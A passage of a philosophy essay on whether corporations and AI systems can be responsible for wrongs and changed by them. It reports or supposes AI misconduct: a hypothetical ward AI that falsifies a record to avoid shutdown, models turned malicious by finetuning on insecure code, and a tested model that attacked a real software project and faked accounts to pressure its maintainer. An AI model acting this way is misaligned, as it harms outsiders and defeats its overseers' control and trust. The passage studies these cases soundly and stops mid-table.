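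Scanlon, Talbert and Smith reply that rational competence is enough. If a man knows that his knife will hurt you and decides that your pain is no reason to put it down, he has in effect judged that you don't matter. You can reasonably resent this even if he could never see things differently. The first group can answer that he hasn't made that judgment unless he understands what it would be for someone to matter, just as a crocodile makes no judgment about whether the people it eats matter.

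Both sides may be right about different kinds of blame. Wang points out in *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge* that blame plausibly has several aims. It might be pointless to ask a psychopath to repent, but still appropriate to protest what he did.

None of this makes psychopaths a clear counterexample to the change condition. Someone who knew what morality requires but could never be moved by it would be like a man with no sense of humour who can predict which jokes will make other people laugh. Such a person could describe moral reasons but not act for them, so he wouldn't be a moral agent. If some psychopaths occasionally act for moral reasons, they are moral agents, but to treat them as counterexamples we would need evidence that their own wrongs could never affect them, which tests involving small sums of money can't provide.

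### Corporations and guilt

The legal scholar Joel Bakan has argued that many corporations fit the profile of a psychopath. Corporations are useful test cases because they can respond to their errors in elaborate ways but presumably feel nothing.

A corporation may be just many people working together rather than an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents. Suppose three hospital managers agree to withdraw a pump only if its sensor is faulty and the fault is dangerous.

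| | Is the sensor faulty? | Is such a fault dangerous? | Withdraw the pump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee adopts the majority view on every question, it will contradict itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the sensor and the danger and basing its decision on those answers. It will then withdraw the pump, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can have beliefs and aims that we can't simply infer from those of its members. They think it can also be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them.

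Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that if corporations can have beliefs and aims of their own, they can also have something equivalent to guilt. On their account, a person who feels guilt believes she is to blame for something and keeps thinking about it. She feels sad, and perhaps angry with herself, accepts harsh treatment, tries to compensate the people she harmed, and is disposed to change. At least part of this comes directly from recognising her fault, not from calculating what will help her.

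Björnsson and Hess imagine a company, Acme, whose new product line pollutes a river. A competitor exposes it, Acme investigates, and the board votes that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts preparing to clean up the river. Meanwhile, employees become a little more careful without anyone telling them to, and their colleagues encourage it, until being careful is normal at Acme. Björnsson and Hess say all this could happen even if every employee privately thought Acme had done nothing wrong.

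An obvious objection is that Acme can't feel guilty, and nobody who works there need feel guilty either. Björnsson and Hess reply that what matters is the function of such feelings. Guilt keeps a person's attention on what she did and motivates her to put it right, and a company can use policies, training and promotions for the same purpose. They add that a company trying to change its values will conflict with its old habits, and that this unwelcome disruption can satisfy the demand that a wrongdoer suffer. This last claim is hard to accept, because disruption hurts the company's employees, who may be innocent. But their argument doesn't need the claim if moral understanding can really change without pain.

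Another worry is that companies apologise only to protect their profits. Björnsson and Hess answer that a company might adopt a policy of compensating its victims partly for the sake of its image, and later follow the policy simply because it is responsible for a harm. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes a similar test, on which a company is sincere if the values it expresses guide what it says or does. According to *Corporate Moral Credit*, a company can deserve credit for acting well even if it also cares about profit. People have mixed motives too, so it would be unfair to hold companies to a higher standard.

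### A mining company after Juukan Gorge

In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up ancient rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to reach iron ore. The site contained evidence of human occupation going back about 46,000 years. The traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, had tried to prevent the blast, but the company had legal permission. Rio Tinto apologised, though in a leaked recording a senior executive told staff that the apology was for the distress and not for the blast. In August the board cut the bonuses of three executives. Investors and Aboriginal groups thought this was far too little, and in September the company announced that all three would leave. It later stopped counting ore near other heritage sites in its reserves, made its mine managers more directly responsible for relations with traditional owners, and agreed with the owners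 of Juukan Gorge to fund a foundation.

Rio Tinto's error clearly led to these reforms, but it is less clear whether the company's own recognition of the error did. If the company changed only because outsiders forced it to, the reform would resemble the operation in which a surgeon alters the nurse's brain so that she can't write a false figure. The weak response in August suggests that pressure mattered a great deal. But people often need pressure before they see what they have done, and some of those who applied it were shareholders, who are arguably part of the company. The decision about ore at other sites is better evidence of recognition than the departures, because it cost money and protected places that most people had never heard of.

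Suppose that Rio Tinto now protects such places because, under its procedures, their importance to the traditional owners is a reason to do so, even where blasting would be legal and no journalist would notice. It would then be acting on a moral reason that it used to ignore. We would call that a moral change in a person even if we didn't know how painful it had been.

A critic may say that Rio Tinto can't really take anything as a reason because it has no experiences. If that is right, the company was never a moral agent, and only the people who ran it did wrong at Juukan Gorge. So either the company can both do wrong and change morally or it can do neither, and its lack of feeling doesn't make it a wrongdoer that can't change morally.

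### The weakest version of the condition

A version of the change condition that fits these cases is much weaker than the one Gaita and Sparrow have in mind:

An entity can do moral wrong only if it can recognise some of its own wrongs, during or after the act, and do something differently because of them.

The nurse whose character resets every night meets this condition because she phones the doctor. The interrogator also meets it because he can see that he is hurting a man for no good reason and can put down his instruments, even though he will be just as cruel tomorrow.

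The argument for this version is that wrongdoing creates new moral reasons. Once the nurse has written the false dose, she has a reason to correct it. It would be strange if she could act for other moral reasons but never for one of this kind.

Someone might object that a being with no memory of its actions could help a man it had injured because he needed help, without recognising that it had wronged him. But if it could act for moral reasons, it could also see a reason against what it was doing and stop before finishing. A being that existed for only a second, and spent it pressing a button out of malice, would have no time to do this but might still have the capacity, just as a person who dies in the middle of a crime may have been capable of regretting it.

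The weak version is plausible largely because it adds little to the definition of a moral agent. It doesn't require remorse or a better character, and the change it does require needn't last until the next day.

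## Whether artificial systems can be responsible

A corporation such as Rio Tinto feels nothing, but it is made up of people who do, and some philosophers think this is why it can be responsible. An AI system is not made up of people. Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of a ward at night. The system is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of human writing, and it reads the charts, sets the pumps and fills in the records. One night it gives a man ten times the prescribed dose of a sedative but records the prescribed dose. In the morning a doctor finds out and asks why. The system replies that it expected the hospital to switch it off if anyone learned of the overdose, but that the man was entitled to the truth and hiding the overdose was wrong.

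Many people would give a worse answer. It is unclear whether anyone is there to give it, and whether the false entry is attributable to the system, something it can answer for, or something we can fairly hold it to account for.

### Whether moral reasons require feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, would regard the reply as empty. Her "moral zombies" give to charity, betray their friends and apologise just as we do, but feel nothing. She thinks algorithms are already a little like them, because they do some of the things that people do. Her argument that neither can be responsible goes roughly like this:

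1. A responsible being must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A being can act for moral reasons only if it values something.
3. A being that can't feel can't value anything.
4. Algorithms can't feel.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping. She says the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason, because the robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. When people think about hurting someone, they remember pain and flinch. This requires some experience of pleasure and pain, though not necessarily of the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

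Véliz is mainly interested in accountability, but if her argument is right, the night system isn't a moral agent and can't be responsible in the other ways either. It can't defend its moral reasons if it never acts for any, and its false entry can't reveal what it values if it values nothing.

Semler rejects the claim that valuing requires feeling. She argues that a being without phenomenal consciousness could have each of four capacities that a moral agent plausibly needs.

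She begins with the standard theory of action, which holds that people act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Being in these states often doesn't feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it has no particular feeling. Desire is a harder case, because wanting something often does have a feeling. But a lecturer who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may feel nothing in particular, and many philosophers define desire by how it combines with belief to produce action.

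Moral agents also need moral concepts, including the concept of pain. Semler admits that a being without consciousness would not know what pain feels like. But she says it could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes people's behaviour. She thinks this is enough to work out one's obligations. Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He says a blind woman with a device that identifies colours could say many true things about red but would miss its connections with moods. He thinks someone without moral emotions would miss something similar about wrongness. Semler answers that the woman could learn that blue calms people, and that it would be strange to say she had no concept of red.

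Semler illustrates responsiveness to moral reasons with a man whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. The man has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against going that way, and take the longer route because of it. Feelings help people do this quickly, but they also mislead them, and Semler doesn't see why feelings are essential.

The last capacity is moral understanding, which someone could lack even while following a moral rulebook perfectly. Semler borrows a list of reasoning abilities from Alison Hills, including explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler adds that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we can't imagine being one.

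The octopus example doesn't help Semler much, because Véliz can reply that we know what our own pain is like and assume that the octopus has something similar. Semler concedes that the people in her examples are all conscious, and that we don't yet know of any being that has moral understanding without consciousness. So she asks us to imagine a zombie that has injured someone. It can explain why it did so and why this was wrong, and it offers to compensate the victim. She doesn't see why we shouldn't hold it responsible just because it doesn't know how an injury feels.

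Véliz would say the zombie doesn't care about the victim. Semler thinks it could desire the victim's recovery in the sense that the lecturer desires a marker, and that this could move it to help. The shopping robot example doesn't settle their disagreement, because a robot that only follows an instruction lacks both feelings and Semler's four capacities. They disagree about a much more capable robot, one that would put the shopping down if somebody collapsed and could explain why. I don't think such a robot would obviously be indifferent merely because it felt nothing.

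Semler's case is strongest for answerability, which depends on grasping reasons and defending what one did. She acknowledges that her argument won't persuade people who base responsibility on emotion, such as Shoemaker, who says accountability requires empathy. Also, a zombie has all our reasoning abilities by definition, but we would have to find out which of them the night system has.

### Punishing a machine

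In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an unmanned aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft knows they are surrendering but kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be expensive. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when the aircraft does it.

Sparrow doesn't think the aircraft could be responsible. To hold someone responsible is to regard her as a proper target of blame and therefore of punishment, so punishing her must make sense. Sparrow thinks that fining the aircraft (if it earned wages), locking it up or destroying it would be a punishment only if the aircraft suffered in a way that we take seriously. Stopping it from playing chess online, for example, would not comfort a dead soldier's family. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the aircraft if we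 later learned that another one had dropped the bomb. A machine like that would be a moral patient, and Sparrow points out that it would then make little sense to send it to die in place of a soldier.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, replies that we punish companies even though a company has no experience of paying a fine. He gives Véliz a similar reply, that people blame a company for dumping sewage in a river without believing it is conscious. The comparison is imperfect because fines hurt shareholders, and some of the anger at a company may be aimed at the people who run it.

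Sparrow's argument may be about only one kind of responsibility, accountability, which is the kind that involves punishment. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The doctor can ask the night system to justify the false entry without wanting it to suffer. Punishment also has aims besides suffering, such as preventing a repetition or making clear that an act was wrong. And if Pereboom is right that nobody deserves to suffer simply for having done wrong, then human responsibility doesn't depend on deserving to suffer either.

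### Whether a language model stands by what it says

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. The same question can therefore get different answers. If the doctor asked the night system twice about the overdose, it might generate a confession the first time and a statement blaming the pharmacy the second.

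*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues against holding language models responsible. Keshet argues that responsible agents must be able to commit themselves to what they do. This requires thoughts that mean something to them, not only to an observer, and the ability to regard their acts as their own. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. If a thermometer shows 22 degrees and the room is colder, it has malfunctioned, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks a model's sentences are like the thermometer's number. A model may state that people ought to keep their promises, and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Keshet regards any reasoning the model writes out first as more text of the same kind.

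This argument is directed against answerability, because it is pointless to ask someone to defend a sentence she never committed herself to. It also casts doubt on attributability, because if nothing in the system amounts to a commitment, the false entry doesn't express one.

Keshet is right that a random selection isn't a choice. But engineers can turn the randomness off, so that the model always produces the most likely token, and presumably Keshet still wouldn't hold it responsible. So the argument depends on the claim that the model's states mean nothing to it. Keshet supports this by pointing out that developers train models to predict the next token, but they also train current models on whether their complete answers succeed. We also may not be able to infer what a mind is like from the process that produced it. Evolution favoured brains that helped our ancestors to reproduce, but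 people care about many other things.

Keshet also considers functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what they do and not on what they are made of. Keshet replies that two systems can give the same outputs without both having states that are meaningful to them. But most functionalists consider a system's internal workings as well as its outputs, so this doesn't refute them.

The point about promises seems more useful, because we can test it. If the night system defended honesty in one conversation and deceit in the next, depending on how the doctor worded the question, it would be hard to believe it was committed to either. If it kept to the same view under pressure, acted on it, and withdrew any statement shown to conflict with it, Keshet would need to explain what was missing. We would have to examine each model to learn whether it does this well enough, because knowing that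 it produces one token at a time doesn't tell us.

### Free will without responsibility

Keshet treats free will as the kind of agency that responsibility requires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, separates the two. For List, a being has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals control what it does. He thinks we should attribute free will to an AI system if doing so best explains its behavior. The system needn't be conscious or unpredictable. List's friends can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol, but he still chooses it.

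Engineers could use his account of control to test the night system's excuse. A goal controls an act if the agent wouldn't have done it without that goal, and would also have done it in similar situations with the goal. The engineers could rerun the night with a version of the system that doesn't aim to avoid being switched off. If this version still falsifies the record, the explanation the original system gave the doctor was false. If it tells the truth, and the system with the goal also lies in other situations where the truth would endanger it, there is reason to attribute the lie to that goal.

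The condition about alternatives looks harder for a computer to meet, because the program may be deterministic. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. A complete description of its circuits may allow only one next step, while a description of its beliefs and goals leaves several open, and the same may be true of human brains. A sceptic could object that any sufficiently vague description leaves several outcomes open. List answers that some descriptions are indispensable. Political scientists can't explain an election without supposing that voters had a choice, and he thinks we may be unable to explain a sophisticated AI system without supposing that it has choices too.

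List doesn't extend this to thermostats or simple chess computers, which we can explain as mechanisms. But he says such an explanation may be impossible in practice for a very complex system. This raises the awkward possibility that researchers could deprive a system of free will by understanding its workings better. List can avoid this because he treats our need to describe something as an agent as evidence that it is one, not as what makes it one.

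Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems are genuine agents, because they work within rigid limits set by their designers and don't truly have goals. List is more cautious about what current systems lack. He grants that many of them act only when prompted, but suggests that they may be like hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and deals with threats that nobody listed in advance. Such a drone doesn't seem to work within rigid limits, and neither does a system that runs a ward.

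Even so, free will isn't enough for responsibility on List's account. He thinks great apes probably have it but largely lack the ability to think morally. His argument therefore answers one objection to every kind of machine responsibility, that machines can't control what they do. It doesn't show that any machine understands why a lie is wrong, so Semler's argument is needed on that point.

### The influence of makers and owners

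Courtenage rejects Véliz's and Sparrow's arguments, but he still thinks current kinds of machines can't be responsible, because people decide what the machines want. Suppose someone secretly alters a man's mind so that he can't conceive of doing anything except harm his neighbour. The man may choose between stealing from the neighbour and slandering him, but he isn't responsible for the result. Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, because the manipulator supplies the man's wishes rather than blocking them.

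Courtenage thinks a designer does the same to a machine. People build machines for a purpose, and they can't rely on a machine unless its design determines what it will aim at and how it will choose. Making some of its choices random wouldn't free it, because the randomness is also part of the design. Letting it rewrite its own code wouldn't free it either, because it would decide what to rewrite by standards that came from the original design.

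People design companies too, with charters and rules. But a company's decisions depend on the decisions of its members, whom nobody designed. The directors may come to care about pollution and change the company's aims for that reason. Engineers can also change a machine's aims, but they aren't part of the machine, so their freedom doesn't make it free.

But the directors didn't choose their genes or their upbringing, which is the difficulty Pereboom's cases about Plum raise. Courtenage could reply that parents have less control over their children than designers have over machines. He accepts that this makes the difference one of degree, so a loose enough design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. He doesn't say how loose the design would have to be.

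The night system doesn't fit the comparison with manipulation very well. The scientists in Pereboom's story want Plum to kill, but nobody at the hospital or the company that built the system wanted it to falsify a record. They may have tried hard to prevent it. They seem more like parents whose child has turned out to be a liar, although neither the system nor the child chose its dishonest character.

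Courtenage's argument counts most strongly against accountability, since it seems unfair to blame anyone for carrying out another person's plan. It counts less against attributability, which on Watson's account doesn't depend on where someone's values came from. So if the night system acts for moral reasons and Courtenage is right, it may be a moral agent that can't be accountable. If the responsibility condition requires accountability, the system would then be a counterexample to it.

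Owners can also change a system after it is built. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* argues that this is why we can't hold an AI system to account. Threats of prison or dismissal influence people because people care about their freedom and their jobs, and can't decide to stop caring. Engineers could build a system that avoided penalties, but its owner or a hacker could remove that aversion almost instantly, or delete its memory of the penalty. The argument doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious.

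This is a good reason not to control AI systems with threats, but a weaker reason to deny that they could be moral agents. If the nurse took a drug that made her indifferent to prison, she would still be responsible for the lie she told beforehand. A being can have a capacity that someone else could remove. Even if someone removed the night system's aversion to penalties, the system might still be able to see that the doctor needed the truth and explain why it withheld it. The argument applies to accountability as courts and employers practise it, but not to answerability.

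### Partial responsibility

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, thinks we may be able to hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. He uses Watson's and Shoemaker's distinctions and focuses on how people hold one another responsible, whereas Floridi and Sanders widen the definition of an agent. The ways he considers include sanctions and a kind of moral development in which a system learns from experience. He admits that these fall short of the responsibility we ascribe to human beings, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are. In a later article, he asks whether responsibility is a fact about an agent that we discover or depends on how we react to the agent, and says that AI systems are too different in kind from us to be responsible as we are.

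A modest view like this is attractive, but it needs a lower limit. The operator who removed beads from Menace's matchboxes after a defeat was correcting it, but it would be odd to say he was holding it responsible. Correcting the night system would be different if it could take part in the argument. Suppose the doctor accuses it of carelessness, and it either shows her that the pharmacy mislabelled the vial, so that she withdraws the accusation, or accepts the accusation and can say what it should have checked. Either response would be at least the beginning of answerability, whether or not anyone could punish the system.

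### Who is left to blame

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns from experience, the people who made it may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming them seems unfair. But if the machine can't be responsible either, there may be nobody to blame.

In Sparrow's example, the programmers may have warned the air force that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and it may have learned to make decisions they never intended. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle but didn't choose the target. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be fully responsible. He thinks somebody must be responsible for every death in a just war, and concludes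 that using these weapons would be wrong.

He reaches this conclusion partly because he assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. We don't treat people that way. If the hospital knows that a nurse falsifies records and still leaves her in charge of a ward, both she and the hospital are responsible when she does it again, though for different things. Similarly, the hospital is responsible for leaving the night system unsupervised, whether or not the system is responsible too. There may still be a gap in responsibility if the hospital took every reasonable precaution, but then the case is closer to an accident than to a crime for which nobody can be blamed.

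Other philosophers worry more that people will blame machines to avoid blame themselves. Véliz thinks that treating algorithms as moral agents would encourage recklessness in those who design and use them, and that punishing a robot would be "mere staging". *A Moral Agency Framework* uses the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that goes unnoticed because people have mistakenly assigned responsibility to something that can't bear it. It also cites Madeleine Elish's warning about the opposite mistake, in which people blame an employee who was supposed to oversee a system but had no real power over it. She calls such employees "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and the doctor on the ward could easily become one.

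These are good reasons for the law to keep humans responsible for what AI systems do, but they aren't evidence about whether an AI system could be responsible too. Similarly, blaming the nurse might let her managers escape criticism for the fourteen-hour shifts. We should try to prevent that, but the risk doesn't make her innocent.

### How people judge machines

Psychologists have studied whether people treat machines as moral agents. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026), in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, reviewed 36 studies and concluded that people see machines as having "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. They found that machines seem more like moral agents when they behave like humans, and that a machine's appearance, the observer's age and culture, and the setting may also matter. Few of the studies measured perceived moral agency directly, because a scale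 for it is quite new. The reviewers also relied on indirect signs such as blame, which is a problem if people can blame something without thinking it is a moral agent.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021), reports two experiments with 200 participants each. The participants read descriptions, adapted from real cases, of decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. Either a person or an AI program made the decision or advised on it, and the participants judged that person or program on eight notions of responsibility. They blamed the programs about as much as the people, and held the two causally responsible to a similar degree. But they assigned people more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present duties and future obligations. They expected both people and programs to justify their decisions.

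The last result resembles a demand for answerability, but someone who wants a justification from a bail program may only want to know how it works, or may want its makers to defend it. Consistent with this, *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) reports a meta-analysis of psychological experiments which finds that ordinary judgements are close to a view on which we call some AI systems moral agents because doing so benefits the people they affect, while praise and blame go to the humans behind the systems.

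These judgements can't settle whether an AI system is responsible, however carefully psychologists measure them. People blame faulty brakes for a crash, and courts once tried animals. If responsibility depends on what a being can understand and control, a majority can be wrong about it. The judgements would matter more if, on one reading of Strawson, people are responsible because their community treats them as responsible. But the reviewers found that a machine's appearance and behaviour affect how people judge it, and its manufacturer decides both. On that reading, a company might make its product more responsible, and perhaps itself less responsible, by giving the product a human face.

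## Whether artificial systems can be morally changed by their errors

When the doctor asked the night system about the overdose, the system said that hiding the overdose had been wrong. A nurse who said this and meant it would probably be more honest the next time. Whether the system would be more honest depends on what happens to its answer, because admitting a mistake doesn't change its weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds. The answer could affect the rest of that conversation, or the software could save it as a note for later ones. The developer could also train the weights further or use the incident in building a successor.

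### Corrections and apologies in a conversation

A language model processes the text of the conversation so far to produce each token, so what the doctor writes can affect everything the system writes afterwards. Suppose she explains that the false record could have led her to treat the man for the wrong condition. An hour later, in the same conversation, a patient falls out of bed, and the system reports it at once, giving as its reason that the doctor needs the truth about this too. The error led to this change, which is moral in content and extends to a new situation. But the change ends with the conversation, because the next one starts from the same weights without that text.

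The weakest version of the change condition requires only that a wrongdoer can recognise some of its wrongs and act differently because of them, even if the effect does not last. An artificial system could therefore satisfy it by correcting a mistake within a single conversation, if it can act for moral reasons and really recognises the mistake.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, doubt that chatbots recognise anything when they apologise. In one of their examples from 2024, a user began a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, but it had to ask what the answer had been about. Magnus and colleagues compare such replies to the recorded voice that apologises for keeping you on hold. They contrast them with what Nick Smith calls a categorical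 apology, in which the wrongdoer, among other things, accepts responsibility, says which moral principle she broke, feels appropriate sorrow and commits to reform. But Smith offers this as an ideal, and most human apologies fall short of it too.

Magnus and colleagues therefore also argue that a chatbot uses the word "I" only because the people who wrote its training text did, so it has no beliefs about itself as the one who erred. It also tends to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not it did anything wrong. A person who did that might just want to smooth things over. And if a chatbot does better after apologising, they argue, the improvement isn't evidence that the apology expressed a change of heart.

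Apologising for everything is good evidence that a system hasn't recognised an error, but a system needn't do that. The night system might reject the doctor's accusation when the pharmacy was at fault. Magnus and colleagues allow that better chatbots could do this, and could also signal credibly that they will avoid similar errors. The doctor would at least learn something true from such an apology about what the system will do next. Magnus and colleagues think the apology still wouldn't express remorse, because chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. But Semler's zombie, which can explain what it did wrong and offer compensation without feeling anything, gives us some reason to doubt that a being must feel remorse to recognise what it did.

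### Notes, retraining and successors

Many systems now save notes about the user or the task and add them to later conversations. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when it nears that limit during a long task, it writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, call such summaries a key component of most long tasks. In late 2026, saved notes and summaries are still the main way for a released model to retain anything from its own work. Researchers are trying to build models that keep adjusting their weights during use, but the weights of most widely used models stay fixed until the developer trains them again.

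A note about a past error can arguably change an artificial system even though it leaves the weights alone. A man with a very poor memory who was once cruel to his brother might write down what he did and why it was wrong, reread this every morning, and be kinder because of it. It would be odd to say that his cruelty hadn't changed him merely because the record of it is in a notebook.

The note's content and author matter more. If the hospital's technicians add "never falsify a record" to the system's notes, the system has acquired a rule but may not have recognised anything wrong with what it did. If the system writes its own account of why the doctor needed the truth, and later reports a fall because of that account, it is closer to the nurse who understands what was wrong with her lie.

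Training changes the model's weights. The developer might collect examples of truthful records and adjust the weights to make text like that more probable. Another method, reinforcement learning, is to run the model on simulated wards, score what it does, and adjust the weights so that it more often does what scored well. Either way, the change lasts and can extend to situations that weren't included in the training. But neither method requires the model to recognise an error. In reinforcement learning, it is the scoring program that has to detect false entries. If it misses some, training may even favour those lies, and the model will then resemble the nurse who learned that nobody compares the records with the vials.

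Developers train a successor model partly to avoid the old model's failures. The successor may behave much better, but the old model's weights stay the same. Similarly, a hospital that rewrites its training course after a scandal may get more honest nurses without changing the nurse who caused the scandal.

### What it is that erred

Whether retraining changes the wrongdoer depends on what the wrongdoer is. Suppose the hospital runs the night system on twenty wards with the same weights, and the system falsifies a record on only one.

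If the run of the model on that ward is what erred, training cannot improve it, because the run has ended. Only a correction made before morning, or a note that lets a later run continue where it stopped, could change it. Treating the run as what erred fits how we would describe that night, because whatever gave the overdose and hid it did so only on that ward.

If the error belongs to the weights, then the same weights produced a lie on one ward and good behavior on nineteen others. Similarly, a bad-tempered man doesn't lose his temper every day. The comparison suggests that the weights are more like a character than like a person who has one. On that view, training could change the character that produced the lie, and the ward's notes could preserve the lie's history. A system with both the weights and the notes would be more like a human wrongdoer than either is alone.

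People also speak of a whole line of models as if it were one agent, as when they say that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has become more honest. A corporation can change morally while its staff come and go, so perhaps a line of models can too. But a corporation's own decisions connect its past with its future, whereas the developer usually decides what a new model will learn from its predecessor's errors. The agent that recognises the error and reforms may therefore be the developer.

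### When training on one fault changes everything else

Training can change much more than the behaviour it targets. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published earlier that year. They trained models that normally behave well, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for programming help with code that has security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave human beings. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers.

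Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested to teach a class. Neither had this effect, so the flaws in the code can't have been the whole cause. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was apparently harming someone who trusted it.

This looks like a change in character, and it resembles Aristotle's claim that people become unjust by doing unjust things. But the code in the examples wasn't the model's own wrongdoing. It is as if the nurse had become callous by copying out thousands of false records that other people wrote. The models also didn't have to recognise anything as a wrong for their behaviour to change.

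There is also some doubt about how deep the change goes. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. On this view, the model has lost some of the restraint that covered up what it had learned before, more than it has acquired a vice. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour, even when these examples were unrelated to the original bad ones. They also found that the bad training had strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters.

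If this explanation is right, the models had learned many ways of behaving from human writing, and training moved them from one to another. We would hesitate to say that a person had a settled character if a few hours of copying could make them malicious or reverse the change. Still, the experiment shows that training on a narrow fault can alter moral conduct far beyond it, and the reversal suggests that a model could improve just as broadly. The experiment does not show whether a model's recognition of its own error could produce such a broad change.

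### Replaying an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published unusually detailed evidence about how models behave when given the same opportunity for wrongdoing again. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected with the exercise, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's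 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute replayed this case in a simulation without internet access. They restarted the task when the model was about to submit the code, using a summary of its earlier work. They edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of information, for a total of 225 per model.

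Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. When they then added a section to the summary telling it outright not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 replays.

The summary works like a stored note, so this experiment also tests how such notes affect behavior. An explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5, but information about the victim didn't, even though the model could explain why that information mattered. Someone who has learned a rule without being moved by the reason for it behaves in roughly the same way.

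The researchers put their question to Mythos 5 in separate runs, so it said the attack would harm someone in a different run from the one in which it attacked. While attacking, models often didn't mention harm. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Aristotle compares a weak-willed person's knowledge to that of someone asleep or drunk, who has it but isn't using it. This may fit Mythos 5 better than the comparison with the weak-willed nurse, who knew the act was wrong and did it anyway.

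Järviniemi and colleagues also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was a fictional character created for the exercise, and it often gave bad reasons for this. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They suspect that training had favoured conclusions that help a model finish its task, but they lacked the detailed information about training needed to confirm this. If they are right, the error resembles the self-deception that Backström attributes to slave owners, who avoided remorse by denying what they knew about the people they enslaved.

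### Why newer models leave Maimonides's test unsettled

To find out whether the behaviour was common, Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 other simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking exercise and an opportunity to attack someone outside the exercise. They tested eight models several times on every scenario.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
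|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
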